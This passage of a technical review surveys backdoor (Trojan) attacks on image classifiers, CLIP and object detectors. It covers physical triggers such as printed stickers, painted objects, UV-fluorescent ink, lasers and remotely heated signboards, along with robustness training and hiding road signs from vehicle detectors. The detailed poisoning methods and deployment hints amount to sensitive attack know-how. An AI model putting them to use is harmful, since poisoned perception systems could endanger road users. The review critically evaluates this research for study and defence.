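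In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) exploited the defence differently by making a particular rotation or shift the trigger. With a rotation trigger, only images turned to the chosen angle set off the Trojan. They report that the attack works in both digital and physical settings. Nguyen and Tran had avoided rotations for their warping trigger to prevent accidental matches.

### Varying the light and the angle

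*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* provides better physical evidence, from tests with objects on people's faces. The researchers retrained the last three layers of a face recognition network on 100 people. Each time the training program used a poisoned photograph, it had a 50% chance of altering the image to imitate distance, viewing angle, a tilted head, different brightness and camera noise. Otherwise it left the photograph unaltered, so that the trigger would still work in good conditions.

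The triggers were a black square 6 centimetres wide, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses. The researchers photographed an attacker in easy and difficult conditions, taking 20 photographs for each setting, and repeated each experiment with five target people. The table gives the average success rates.

| Trigger | Easy conditions, ordinary training | Easy, altered images | Difficult conditions, ordinary training | Difficult, altered images |
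|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

Even the glasses almost always failed in difficult conditions after ordinary training, so a large object alone is not enough. Wenger and colleagues also trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of images, which may have helped their sunglasses trigger keep working under heavy blur and noise.

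The Trojan learned this tolerance from a small number of poisoned photographs. With the square as the trigger and one target person, 50 poisoned photographs, about 0.5% of the training set, gave a 90% success rate in difficult conditions, compared with 15% for ordinary training. Adding more poisoned photographs to ordinary training did not fix its low success rate. The paper states that the model's normal performance did not decline, but its tables don't give the Trojaned models' accuracy on clean images.

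The design has a weakness that Li, Zhai and colleagues had been careful to avoid, because the program altered only the poisoned photographs. The model may have learned to associate strange angles and poor light with the target person, which would raise the success rate in the conditions where ordinary training failed. Testing photographs of the attacker in the same conditions without the trigger would have settled the question, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't separate the effects of the five kinds of alteration, so it can't show which of them helped.

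### Training for compression

Xue, Wang and colleagues trained Trojans to survive compression. Their program showed the network both a poisoned image $x'$ and a compressed copy $c(x')$, and minimised this quantity:

$$\ell(x') + \ell(c(x')) + \alpha\,\lVert E(x') - E(c(x'))\rVert_2$$

The first two terms are the usual losses, which are low when the network gives both images the target label. In the third term, $E$ is the list of values that an image produces in one of the network's last layers. This term grows as the lists for the two images become more different, so minimizing it trains the network to represent the images similarly. The researchers used the last layers because early layers react more to the fine detail that compression removes. They set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.1.

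The researchers tested the same three triggers that compression had weakened after ordinary training. The clean accuracy figures list the ordinary Trojan first, then the tolerant one.

| Trigger | Images | JPEG | JPEG 2000 | WebP | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 84.4%, 83.4% |
| "TEST" | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 84.3%, 84.0% |
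| Computed patch | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 84.7%, 83.8% |
| Random noise | Faces | 81.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.4%, 96.1% |
| "TEST" | Faces | 99.5% | 96.1% | 99.1% | 96.6%, 95.5% |
| Computed patch | Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 97.2%, 95.6% |

The improvement was largest for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, which had succeeded only 6.6% of the time after JPEG compression. Training the Trojan to tolerate changes in its trigger lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points, too little for most users to notice.

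Making the Trojan survive JPEG compression also required extra poisoned images, though not many. On CIFAR-10, the researchers started with 1,000 uncompressed images containing the noise. Adding 300 compressed copies raised the success rate after compression to 75.0%, and adding 600 raised it to 95.0%. The 3,000 copies used in the main experiment raised it only slightly further, to 98.8%.

An attacker may not know which compression method a website uses. When the researchers trained with JPEG alone, the noise still worked on 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images compressed with JPEG 2000 and 72.4% of those compressed with WebP. The figures for faces were similar. Training with JPEG therefore gave the Trojan some tolerance of the other two methods, but training with all three worked much better.

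The comparison Trojan wasn't trained on compressed images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the extra loss term and how much from the compressed copies alone. This matters because anyone who can poison a dataset can add compressed copies to it, but only someone who runs the training can add a term to the loss.

### Objects that differ from image to image

Programmed alterations cover only the changes an attacker thinks to include. Wang, Chen and colleagues varied the trigger itself, using generative models to add a realistic object to each poisoned image. They call their trigger VSSC, for visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible.

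First, the language model GPT-4 lists everyday objects that would look natural with every class in the dataset. An image generator then adds each object to some sample pictures, and a model that can answer questions about images checks whether the object is present and fits the scene. For a collection of food photographs, nuts passed this check 86% of the time and ice cubes 5%, so the researchers used nuts. The generator then paints the chosen object into the images that the attacker wants to poison, adjusting its position, size and lighting to suit each one. When the object is a red flower, for example, no two painted flowers are quite alike, so the model trained on these images has to learn what red flowers have in common.

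The red flower worked on recaptured photographs of dogs, and this result held in other settings. The table compares the painted objects, a flower for dogs and nuts for food, with the best of seven other triggers. Warping has its own column because many of the models trained with it had lost most of their accuracy.

| Pictures | Network | Poisoning rate | Painted object | Best of seven others | Warping (clean accuracy) |
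|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | ResNet-18 | 5% | 97.6% | 26.2% | 76.2% (33.3%) |
| Food | ResNet-18 | 5% | 93.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% (50.0%) |
| Dogs | ResNet-18 | 10% | 95.2% | 26.2% | 73.8% (50.0%) |
| Food | ResNet-18 | 10% | 100% | 26.7% | 96.7% (3.3%) |
| Dogs | VGG19-BN | 5% | 90.5% | 47.6% | 11.9% (73.8%) |
| Food | VGG19-BN | 5% | 96.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% (36.7%) |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance, even with such small samples. The effect of recapture on the accuracy of the models with painted triggers is less clear. In the first food test, the model with the painted trigger got a third of the clean recaptured photographs wrong. The clean accuracies listed for the painted objects in the last four rows probably don't describe recaptured photographs. No whole number of correct answers out of 42 or 30 photographs would give those figures, and two of them are identical to the figures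 for the original files.

The comparison also includes no patch trained with changes of light and angle, which would be the strongest alternative. The training included random cropping and flipping, yet the black-and-white grid succeeded on at most 10% of recaptured photographs. The Trojan's tolerance of movement and changes in size evidently did not extend to the changes in colour and sharpness that printing and photography introduce.

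A test on face verification isolates the effect of variation better. In face verification, a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. For one Trojan, the researchers pasted a photograph of a pair of green glasses onto the training faces. For another, the generator painted green glasses that differed from face to face. The researchers poisoned only 1% of the training images. Both Trojans succeeded about 91% of the time on image files. When people wore real glasses, the pasted version succeeded 63.3% of the time and the painted version 80.5%, even though the pasted photograph showed the same pair that people wore. A Trojan trained with painted bandanas succeeded 91.6% of the time when people wore real ones. The test used just 50 photographs of people wearing each trigger, and its success rates may be too high, like those for the chequered patch on faces.

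The painted objects also worked well as triggers after recapture in object detection. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the detector YOLOv4 missed 95.4% of objects when the trigger was a beach ball and 98.7% when it was a lemon, compared with 80.3% for a chequered patch. The painted objects were less effective against Faster R-CNN, at 58.8% and 59.2%, and the chequered patch failed completely.

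An attacker who relies on real objects as triggers needs more poisoned images to make a Trojan tolerate variation. Like the Trojans for real red flowers, those for dog harnesses, nuts and strawberries responded reliably to real objects only at a high poisoning rate. At 5%, they succeeded on 59–68% of photographs, depending on the object and network. At 30%, they succeeded on 81–100%, but few attackers could supply almost a third of a victim's training data. Even raising the rate from 5% to 10% lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

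The painted objects are plainly visible, so they must look ordinary to avoid suspicion. Forty people tried to tell ten pictures with a painted harness from ten with a real one, and they were wrong 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They were wrong 35.4% of the time about warped pictures and 34.3% about pictures with noise from an encoder, but the tasks differed because only the harness pictures had the same object in both groups. The participants did not consider the pictures' labels, but someone checking the training data could notice that a boxer in a harness was labelled "Maltese dog". A Trojan that responds to any harness may also cause false activations.

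### Printed stickers on household objects

*BadCLIP++* combines a fixed sticker pattern with training designed to make the model's response to it more stable. The target model was CLIP, which learns to match images with descriptions. The attackers continued its training on 500,000 pairs of images and captions, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. In each poisoned image, they placed a pattern resembling a QR code at a random position, covering about 0.5% of the picture. They also worked references to a banana into these images' captions so that CLIP would match the pattern with bananas.

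They had computed the pattern so that images containing it would produce values inside the model that were similar to each other and close to those of real banana pictures. Additional loss terms strengthened the link between the poisoned images and captions, and limited changes to parameters that mattered for clean images. The trigger therefore had some of the advantages of the patches that Liu, Ma and colleagues computed from a model's neurons. The black-and-white design was also meant to survive printing better than a coloured patch.

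In the test with printed stickers on more than ten kinds of object, the researchers compared the new Trojan with five older methods.

| Method | Success, image files | Success, photographed stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of Gu and colleagues | 97.0% | 17.9% |
| TrojVQA | 98.3% | 16.0% |
| BadEncoder | 89.0% | 0% |
| VL-Trojan | 2.7% | 0% |
| BadCLIP, the predecessor | 98.8% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.0% |

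The attack had been almost perfect on files but failed on about a third of the photographs. The older methods did far worse, although VL-Trojan had barely worked on files either. The tolerance lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images only slightly, from 59.7% to 58.9%, about the same loss as with most of the other attacks.

The researchers deliberately bent and turned some stickers, partly covered others, and varied the light, the distance and the camera angle. They reported a single success rate for all these conditions combined, so the result doesn't show which conditions caused the failures. They name angle, light and partial covering as remaining limitations. They don't give the number of photographs in their description of the experiment.

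The sticker test also doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the additional training terms. Without the terms that require control of training, the attack still succeeded on 98.9% of image files, but the researchers did not report a sticker test for that version, so it is unclear how well the stickers would work for an attacker who can only contribute data. They also tested the stickers only on undefended models. Further training on clean data barely weakened the Trojan when the trigger was in image files, but nobody has shown that the same is true for printed stickers.

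## How closely a trigger must match, and who can notice it

A Trojan that responds to a bent sticker in poor light may also respond to something that only resembles the sticker. Reese and colleagues also note that the more variation in the trigger a Trojan tolerates, the more inputs activate it. An attacker usually wants few false activations, because each one is a mistake that could lead someone to investigate.

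A Trojan's precision describes how narrow a range of inputs activates it. A precise Trojan responds to the attacker's trigger and almost nothing else. Stealth is a separate property. Sunglasses are visible to everyone, but a Trojan triggered by them could respond to only one pair or to dark glasses in general. A Trojan triggered by an invisible watermark could be just as narrow or broad. Stealth depends on who is looking. Someone who checks training data sees each image next to its label and can study it at leisure, while a bystander usually sees the scene for only a few seconds. A program that examines files can detect numerical differences that no person would see.

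### How tolerance limits faintness

A trigger cannot be both very faint and very tolerant. Let $x$ be a clean image that the model labels correctly, and let $T(x)$ be the same image with the trigger. Measure the size of a change by the largest amount it adds to or subtracts from any pixel value, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$. Now suppose the Trojan still works after every disturbance $\delta$ of size $r$ or less:

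$$f(T(x)+\delta)=y_t \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le r$$

One possible disturbance is $\delta = x - T(x)$, which removes the trigger and leaves the clean image. If the trigger changed the image by $r$ or less, this disturbance would be within the limit, and the model would have to give the target label to the clean image. It doesn't, so the trigger must be larger:

$$\lVert T(x)-x\rVert_\infty > r$$

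A watermark that changes pixels by at most 8 levels can't survive every disturbance of up to 8 levels, however the model is trained, because one of those disturbances subtracts the watermark.

If the clean image must also keep its correct label after any disturbance of size $s$ or less, the trigger must change the image by more than $r+s$. Otherwise, some image on the straight line between the two versions would be within $s$ of the clean image and within $r$ of the triggered one, and the model would have to give it two labels. If $r$ and $s$ are both 8, at least one pixel value must change by more than 16 levels.

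Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) discuss the same conflict in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They define a trigger as a small change that produces the target label with high probability, and point out that such a change seems impossible if the trigger and the model both withstand small disturbances. They therefore require only that *most* disturbances leave the label unchanged, which is much easier when an image has many pixels.

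In the same grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a different trigger moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels. Noise that moves each pixel by 8 levels in a random direction cancels this trigger in about half of the pixels and doubles it in the rest. These effects nearly balance, so the overall match with the trigger pattern typically changes by only one part in 224, or about 0.4%. In a one-pixel image, the same noise would erase the trigger half the time. A faint trigger spread over many pixels can therefore survive a lot of random noise, but someone who knows the pattern can remove it by subtracting it.

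Cameras produce more than random noise, but they don't produce every possible disturbance. If a dark sign stands against a bright sky, moving the image by one pixel can change values along the sign's edge by 200 levels or more. A model can learn to ignore such shifts without learning to ignore every change of 200 levels. A weaker form of the argument still applies to camera effects. A Trojan can't tolerate a change that turns the triggered image back into a clean one, so no amount of training can make a sticker work after the software has cropped it out of the picture.

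The size of a pixel change also doesn't reliably predict how visible it is, as the white squares and the encoder's noise showed. A solid white square on a black background changes its pixels by 255 levels, which allows a much looser match than a faint pattern does. Most physical triggers are like the square because they change a small part of the image by a large amount.

### Do digital triggers need an exact match?

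An attacker can reproduce a digital trigger exactly, so a Trojan could in principle respond only to one exact pattern. To test for this, Chen and colleagues added a different pattern, which they call a wrong key, to images of people other than the target and counted how often the model still gave the target label. The rate was 0% for other blended patterns and other pairs of glasses, and it was also 0% for the models trained partly on photographs of real glasses. They dropped their 85% confidence threshold for this test, so low-confidence predictions of the target label would also have counted.

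However, the researchers picked the wrong keys themselves and did not search for ones that would activate the Trojan. Their model also had 1,283 people to choose from, so a mistaken answer would rarely have named the target by chance.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, did search. For each trigger, a program looked for the largest change to the pattern that still activated the Trojan. They turned the result into a score called exclusivity:

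$$\text{exclusivity} = 1-\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_{\max}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_b\rVert}\right)^{(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change the program found that still leaves the trigger working, and $\delta_b$ is the largest change the permitted pixel values allow. The exponent depends on the range of those values, from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, and on the number of pixels $N$ in the trigger. A score near 100% means almost any change stops the trigger from working, while a score of 0% means the pattern can change by as much as $\delta_b$ and still work.

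The score falls to zero only in extreme cases. For a patch of 36 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the exponent is 6, so a trigger that still worked after half of the greatest possible change would score about 98%. The table gives the averages over 100 poisoned images for four types of trigger. Abbasi and colleagues explain that the last type, the Input-Aware attack, uses a generator network to produce a different trigger for each image.

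| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random pixels | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Hello Kitty blended at 0.2 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 29.3% |
| Noise from an encoder | 22.0% | 23.3% | 43.0% |
| Input-Aware | 6.2% | 14.8% | 38.2% |

On CIFAR-10 and road signs, the program found working patterns almost as far from the original patch as pixel values allow. The encoder's noise scored higher. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise's small permitted range and partly to its dependence on the image. All the scores were higher on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but that test also used a different network, so the number of classes may not be the reason.

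The score describes the most distant working pattern the program could find, not the typical one. A program that can change a patch freely may also find one that fools the model for reasons unrelated to the Trojan, as an adversarial example does. The researchers did not run the same search on models without a Trojan, which would have helped to distinguish such patches from those that activate the Trojan.

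Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, did include such a comparison. They acted as an outsider who had a copy of a Trojaned model but didn't know its trigger or training data. To make the model less sensitive to tiny changes, they made many noisy copies of each image, cleaned them up with another network and took the model's most common answer. They then altered test images until this steadier version got them wrong. Many of the altered images contained dense patches of colour, often similar to the colours of the hidden trigger. They cropped out a patch, or made a plain square in its colour, and added it to other images.

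The table gives results for models that classify images into five ImageNet classes. The original trigger was a square of random colours, 30 pixels wide, and the attackers planted it in three ways. The random crops came from the same altered images, but nobody had chosen them by eye.

| Way of planting the Trojan | Original trigger | New trigger | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Gu and colleagues | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
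| Hidden-trigger poisoning | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label poisoning | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

Triggers that nobody had planted worked better than the originals. The originals were fairly weak, which made them easier to beat. The 89.2% figure is for the best of several triggers the researchers made for that model. Their method also worked on 80 TrojAI models with patch triggers, where average success ranged from 98.8% in the simplest of four rounds to 82.2% in the hardest.

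To test whether other people could do this, Sun and colleagues gave their tool to five people with a basic knowledge of machine learning. The patches these people made succeeded 97% of the time on Trojaned models and 6% of the time on clean ones. Randomly cropped patches succeeded 8% of the time on Trojaned models and 3% on clean ones. This is good evidence that the patches people made exploited the Trojan rather than a general weakness of image classifiers. The evidence applies only to patch triggers, since the researchers did not try the method on blends, warps or filters.

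Abad and colleagues looked for alternatives to a wider range of triggers. They first measured the average shift that the original trigger causes in the values of one of the network's last layers. For each new image, they then searched for a pixel change that produced the target label and shifted those values in the same direction. With changes of up to 32 levels, the method succeeded on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18 models with a patch, blended or warping Trojan, and on 92.4% for an Input-Aware one. The weakest result was 63.4%, for an Input-Aware Trojan on TinyImageNet.

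These figures are harder to interpret than those of Sun and colleagues because the program computes a separate change for each image, as an adversarial attack does. A standard adversarial attack had already made the patch model give the target label for 98.2% of CIFAR-10 images with changes of only 8 levels. The researchers tested the original trigger on clean models, where it had almost no effect, but did not report how often their computed changes worked on those models.

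The direction does matter. Moving the model's internal values for 100 clean images along it raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. But in a model without a Trojan, moving the internal values toward those of any class would probably raise that class's probability too.

When the researchers altered images to cause any misclassification, the target label was among the labels the Trojaned models assigned least often. For the warping Trojan on CIFAR-10, 1.03% of the altered images received it. This suggests that a Trojaned model doesn't default to the target label whenever it misclassifies an image.

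The results of the wrong-key test and the searches are therefore compatible. A pattern chosen without knowledge of the model rarely activates the Trojan, but someone who has a copy of the model can often find a substitute for a patch trigger. Anyone else who can download the model may therefore be able to use the attacker's Trojan, even if ordinary users never activate it.

### Look-alike objects

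Physical triggers carry a different risk, which is that people may activate the Trojan by accident with similar objects. How often this happens depends on how broadly the Trojan responds and how common those objects are. Suppose 1,000 people a day pass a door camera, one in 200 wears glasses much like the trigger, and the Trojan responds to 80% of those glasses. The system would then misidentify four people a day, and someone would probably investigate before long. A faint computed watermark avoids this risk because nothing like it occurs in everyday scenes.

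Few experiments have directly measured how closely a trigger must match. Chen and colleagues' test with other glasses comes closest, and its 0% attack success rate suggests that a Trojan trained on one particular pair can be quite precise. Dao and colleagues measured a related but different problem, false activations caused by the right object on the wrong person.

There is less evidence about Trojans trained on objects that vary from image to image, where the risk of accidental activation should be greatest. If a Trojan responds to red flowers in general, an attacker can trigger it with any red flower, but other people can also trigger it by accident. To measure its precision, researchers would need to test it on near misses such as pink flowers and red balloons, which the published success rates for real flowers don't cover.

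An attacker can make the model respond to fewer variations of the trigger by training it on correctly labelled images that contain near copies, much as Nguyen and Tran did with randomly disturbed warps. But the more near copies the model learns to ignore, the more likely it is to miss the real trigger when a camera blurs or discolours it.

### What each observer sees

The limit on tolerance applies only to the image used during the attack. The faint glasses that Chen and colleagues hid in their training photographs were exempt, but the solid glasses they used in the attack had to meet the limit, so the attack suits an unattended door camera better than a staffed entrance.

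Faintness can also hide poisoned images from a simple program. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images, measured how far each one was from the average, and removed the most distant 5%. This removed none of the poisoned images from either the faint glasses attack or the attack that uses noisy copies of one photograph. Ordinary photographs already differ so much in background, lighting and pose that a faint pair of glasses adds little to an image's distance from the average. Counting the images for each person didn't help either, because the numbers were already very uneven. A program that measures the right feature can do much better, as Zeng and colleagues showed with high frequencies.

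Researchers often use automatic scores to judge whether a person would notice a change, but these scores can disagree. Abad and colleagues used two common ones. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, and equals 0 if they are identical. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with the alternative triggers computed for the patch model.

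| Change to the image | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| White square, 3 pixels wide | 0.018 | 0.942 |
| Hello Kitty blended at 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.495 |
| Warping | 0.007 | 0.943 |
| Alternative trigger, up to 8 levels | 0.127 | 0.252 |
| Alternative trigger, up to 32 levels | 0.127 | 0.219 |

The white square does well on both scores, although anyone who looks at the corner can see it. Abad and colleagues call the alternative triggers stealthy because their LPIPS values are far below 0.5, the level above which they expect people to notice a change. But these triggers have an SSIM of about 0.25, which normally indicates severe distortion. The LPIPS value also stays the same when the permitted change quadruples, so it is a doubtful measure of visibility here. Showing images to people, as Nguyen and Tran did, gives more convincing evidence.

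An attacker who uses an everyday object as a trigger accepts that people will see it and relies on them to think nothing of it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, tried to choose such a trigger systematically for road signs. They scored examples of real graffiti on six points, including how common the subject was, how hard it was to draw and how much it interfered with reading the sign. A red heart in the upper half of the sign scored best. The researchers assigned these scores themselves. Favouring common, easily drawn designs also has a drawback, because other people may paint them on signs. The researchers report no test with ordinary graffiti that resembles the trigger.

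### Triggers that an attacker can switch on

A sticker on a road sign affects every vehicle that passes until someone removes it, and an attacker who returns for it may be caught. A trigger that the attacker can turn on and off would affect only chosen vehicles and cause fewer false activations. Researchers have tried making such triggers with fluorescent ink, lasers and heat.

Yuan and colleagues painted their heart-shaped trigger in ink that is transparent in normal light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker has to reach the sign once to paint it, and can later switch on the lamp from a short distance. The researchers assume that the attacker also trains the model. They photographed the glowing ink under various conditions, used software to generate the stages in between, and added these hearts to pictures of signs. They trained two object detectors and two models that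 answer questions about images. The Trojans made the models overlook a sign, read a blank sign as a stop sign, or mistake another sign for a stop sign.

The main test used 104 photographs of signs 60 centimetres wide. The phone camera and a 120-watt lamp were both 5 metres from the sign, and the surrounding light measured 1,000 lux, roughly that of an overcast day. The attack succeeded between 94.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, the training data and the attacker's aim. Brighter surroundings made the glow harder to see and weakened the attack in results for three models.

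| Surrounding light | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.3% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.5% | 90.4% | 83.7% |

Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux, so the table doesn't cover a bright day. In a separate weather test, success rates were 91.4% to 96.2% in sunny conditions, higher than at 3,000 lux. That is hard to explain unless the sign was in shade or the sun was low, but the researchers don't give the light level for that test. Rain and fog lowered the success rates to between 87.5% and 93.3%.

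The lamp is the attack's main practical constraint. At 40 watts, the success rate fell to between 83.7% and 89.4% on the three models tested. Going above 100 watts made little difference because the ink could hardly glow any more brightly. Moving the lamp up to 5 metres away barely reduced success, but the attack may fail if the lamp is more than 20 metres away. Success also dropped when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, where the sign was becoming too small to recognise. The researchers suggest hiding the lamp in roadside bushes or carrying it on a drone.

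Bystanders can't see the trigger while the lamp is off, but during the attack, a driver who looks at the sign can see a red heart on it. Someone who inspects the sign later in ordinary light wouldn't see it, although an ultraviolet torch would reveal the ink.

An attacker who uses a laser doesn't have to prepare the sign. In *LaserGuider* (2024), the attacker trains the Trojan with a digital imitation of a laser spot, then points a laser at a real road sign as a vehicle approaches. Switching the laser off removes the trigger and leaves nothing on the sign. The attacker can also move the spot from one sign to the next, which would allow several attacks on the same moving vehicle. But Yuan and colleagues point out that people can see the laser and may be able to trace it to the attacker. They say their own attack avoids this because it uses ultraviolet light, which is invisible, but a powerful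 lamp within a few metres of a sign could still attract attention.

A heat trigger can stay invisible to bystanders even during the attack. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that use thermal cameras, which record infrared radiation from warm objects and can work in darkness or smoke. A coloured sticker is a poor trigger for these detectors because most of its pattern disappears in a thermal image. The researchers instead attached an electric heater to a small signboard and controlled the heater's temperature remotely. The heater cost less than five US dollars to make.

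They measured how temperature $t$ affects the brightness $p$ of a pixel in their thermal images and fitted this curve:

$$p = 1.4221\times10^{-4}\,t^4 - 15.476$$

With $t$ in degrees Celsius, the image goes from black at about 18 degrees to white at about 37. Near 30 degrees, each extra degree adds about 15 brightness levels, so a modest change in temperature can give the attacker a strong signal. The researchers trained the model to respond differently at different temperatures.

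In one version, the signboard is on a car, and the detector misses the car or labels it a person only while the board is within a chosen temperature range. In the other, a heated pole or street sign affects every car within a distance determined by its temperature. The attacker needs to poison only part of the training data. In tests with a thermal camera at a road junction and in a car park, the attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time on average and 98.38% at best. The researchers counted only cars that the detector could find without the trigger, so its ordinary failures did not raise the success rate.

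With a narrower trigger temperature range, a sun-warmed sign is less likely to activate this Trojan by accident, but the heater has to hold its temperature more steadily in wind and rain. A passer-by would see only an ordinary signboard, but someone watching the thermal video could see a rectangle change brightness when the attacker pressed the button.

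## Object detectors, vehicles and robots

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one picture and checked one label. A car or a robot works from a stream of pictures, called frames, often at 30 or more a second. Its model usually has to locate objects as well as name them, and the machine acts on many answers in a row.

Movement changes the trigger's size and angle from frame to frame. In a simple camera, an object's width in the image is its real width multiplied by the focal length and divided by its distance. If the focal length corresponds to 1,000 pixels, a 6-centimetre sticker on a road sign is 1 pixel wide at 60 metres, 6 pixels at 10 metres and 12 pixels at 5 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes about four seconds, or 120 frames at 30 frames a second, to get from 60 metres to 5. If the Trojan needs a sticker at least 6 pixels wide, it acts only in the last 11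 frames or so, after more than 100 frames in which the model could have identified the sign correctly. In a test on a single close-up photograph, like the one Gu and colleagues took of a stop sign with a Post-it note, the same Trojan would still count as a complete success.

A trigger's average success rate over many photographs can also mislead. Suppose a trigger hides a stop sign in 90% of photographs, and the attacker needs the sign to stay hidden for 30 frames. If frames were independent, the chance of that would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. But neighbouring frames look alike, so the detector's failures tend to come in runs, and a trigger with the same 90% average could keep the sign hidden for the whole final approach. How long the error has to last also depends on the attacker's aim, and making a car brake for a stop sign that isn't there might take only a few frames.

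### Real signs and cars on video

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. An attacker can try to make the detector mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that doesn't exist.

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, placed real trigger objects in outdoor scenes and filmed them from moving cars and drones. They tested several detectors on traffic signs and vehicles. The usual way to plant a Trojan is to paste a trigger into training images. This works on classifiers, but they found that it did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. Their method, Morphing, adds objects with photographed triggers to empty parts of the training scenes. In their published videos, the trigger makes a detector read give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as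 motorcycles. Other videos, on their page *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, show stop signs and five other kinds of sign disappearing from the detector's output. The videos are better evidence than photographs that the effect lasts, but they don't show how often it occurs.

*BadDet+* used the traffic-sign part of this test set and found a problem with the usual attack success rate. A detector can put two boxes on one sign, and the usual rate counts the attack as a success if one box has the target label, even if the other has the correct label. *BadDet+* therefore also measured how often the detector still found the correct label. The table gives both figures for real signs with a blue square as the trigger. BadDet is an earlier attack that only changes the training data.

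| Detector | BadDet: target label, correct label | Morphing: target, correct | BadDet+: target, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8%, 81.2% | 76.7%, 82.7% | 85.2%, 44.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1%, 99.0% | 75.7%, 84.0% | 89.8%, 26.8% |
| DINO | 79.8%, 22.2% | 42.1%, 34.3% | 81.5%, 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1%, 21.8% | 73.7%, 30.1% | 67.7%, 30.9% |

By the usual measure, BadDet's attack on Faster R-CNN succeeds on 94.1% of signs. But the detector also gave the correct label for 99.0% of them, so a car might well obey the real sign.

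The results for DINO and YOLOv5 fit the finding of Doan and colleagues less well. BadDet pastes its trigger digitally, but on these two detectors it usually replaced the correct label on real signs and did better than Morphing. *BadDet+* sorted the signs into broad categories and ran Morphing in its own setup, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Digital poisoning seems to fail against some detectors and not others.

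The BadDet+ attack changes the training loss to suppress the correct label. Whenever a predicted box largely overlaps an object with the trigger, the program adds this penalty:

$$-\log\left[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\right], \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $z$ is the detector's score for the correct label and $\tau$ is a threshold. A score 3 below the threshold adds only 0.05 to the loss, while a score 3 above it adds 3.05. Training therefore lowers the score for the correct label, and the ordinary part of the loss trains the detector to give the target label or to report nothing. The attacker must control training to do this. The researchers also tried raising the poisoning rate of the older attacks, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN produced some double labels even at a rate of 100%.

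Hiding real signs was harder than hiding signs in edited images. BadDet+ made the four detectors miss 93.0% to 97.8% of signs with the trigger in edited images, but only 59.6% to 85.2% of real signs with it. Morphing, which the researchers had to adapt for this test, hid 7.7% to 54.9% of the real signs. These figures count signs in separate images, so they don't measure how long a sign would stay hidden from a passing car.

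Trigger size accounts for some of the difficulty. In another *BadDet+* test, on everyday objects, an older attack trained with a fixed-size trigger hid only 32% to 38% of objects when the trigger's size varied with the object's. Training with randomly sized triggers raised this to between 55% and 80%. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already proposed a trigger that changes size with the object to imitate distance. *DETOUR* (2026) extends the idea to viewing angle by training on a real mug seen from many sides.

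Clothing can also serve as a trigger. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) assembled about 11,800 images and video frames with triggers such as T-shirts and hats, to study Trojans that make a detector miss a person near the trigger. Yin and colleagues used heated signboards as triggers, which worked as well with a real thermal camera as on benchmark images, where their best success rate was 98.21%.

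### A relation between objects as the trigger

Light, distance and angle all change how an object looks, but they have less effect on where it is relative to other objects. *CIS-BA* uses such a relation as the trigger: a person holding an umbrella overhead. Neither the person nor the umbrella has to look a particular way. The Trojan is meant to act when the boxes around them satisfy these conditions, with $y$ measured downwards from the top of the image:

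$$y^{\text{top}}_{\text{umbrella}} < y^{\text{top}}_{\text{person}} < y^{\text{bottom}}_{\text{umbrella}}, \qquad x^{\text{left}}_{\text{umbrella}} < x^{\text{left}}_{\text{person}} < x^{\text{right}}_{\text{person}} < x^{\text{right}}_{\text{umbrella}}$$

The top of the person's head is level with some part of the umbrella, and the umbrella extends past the person on both sides.

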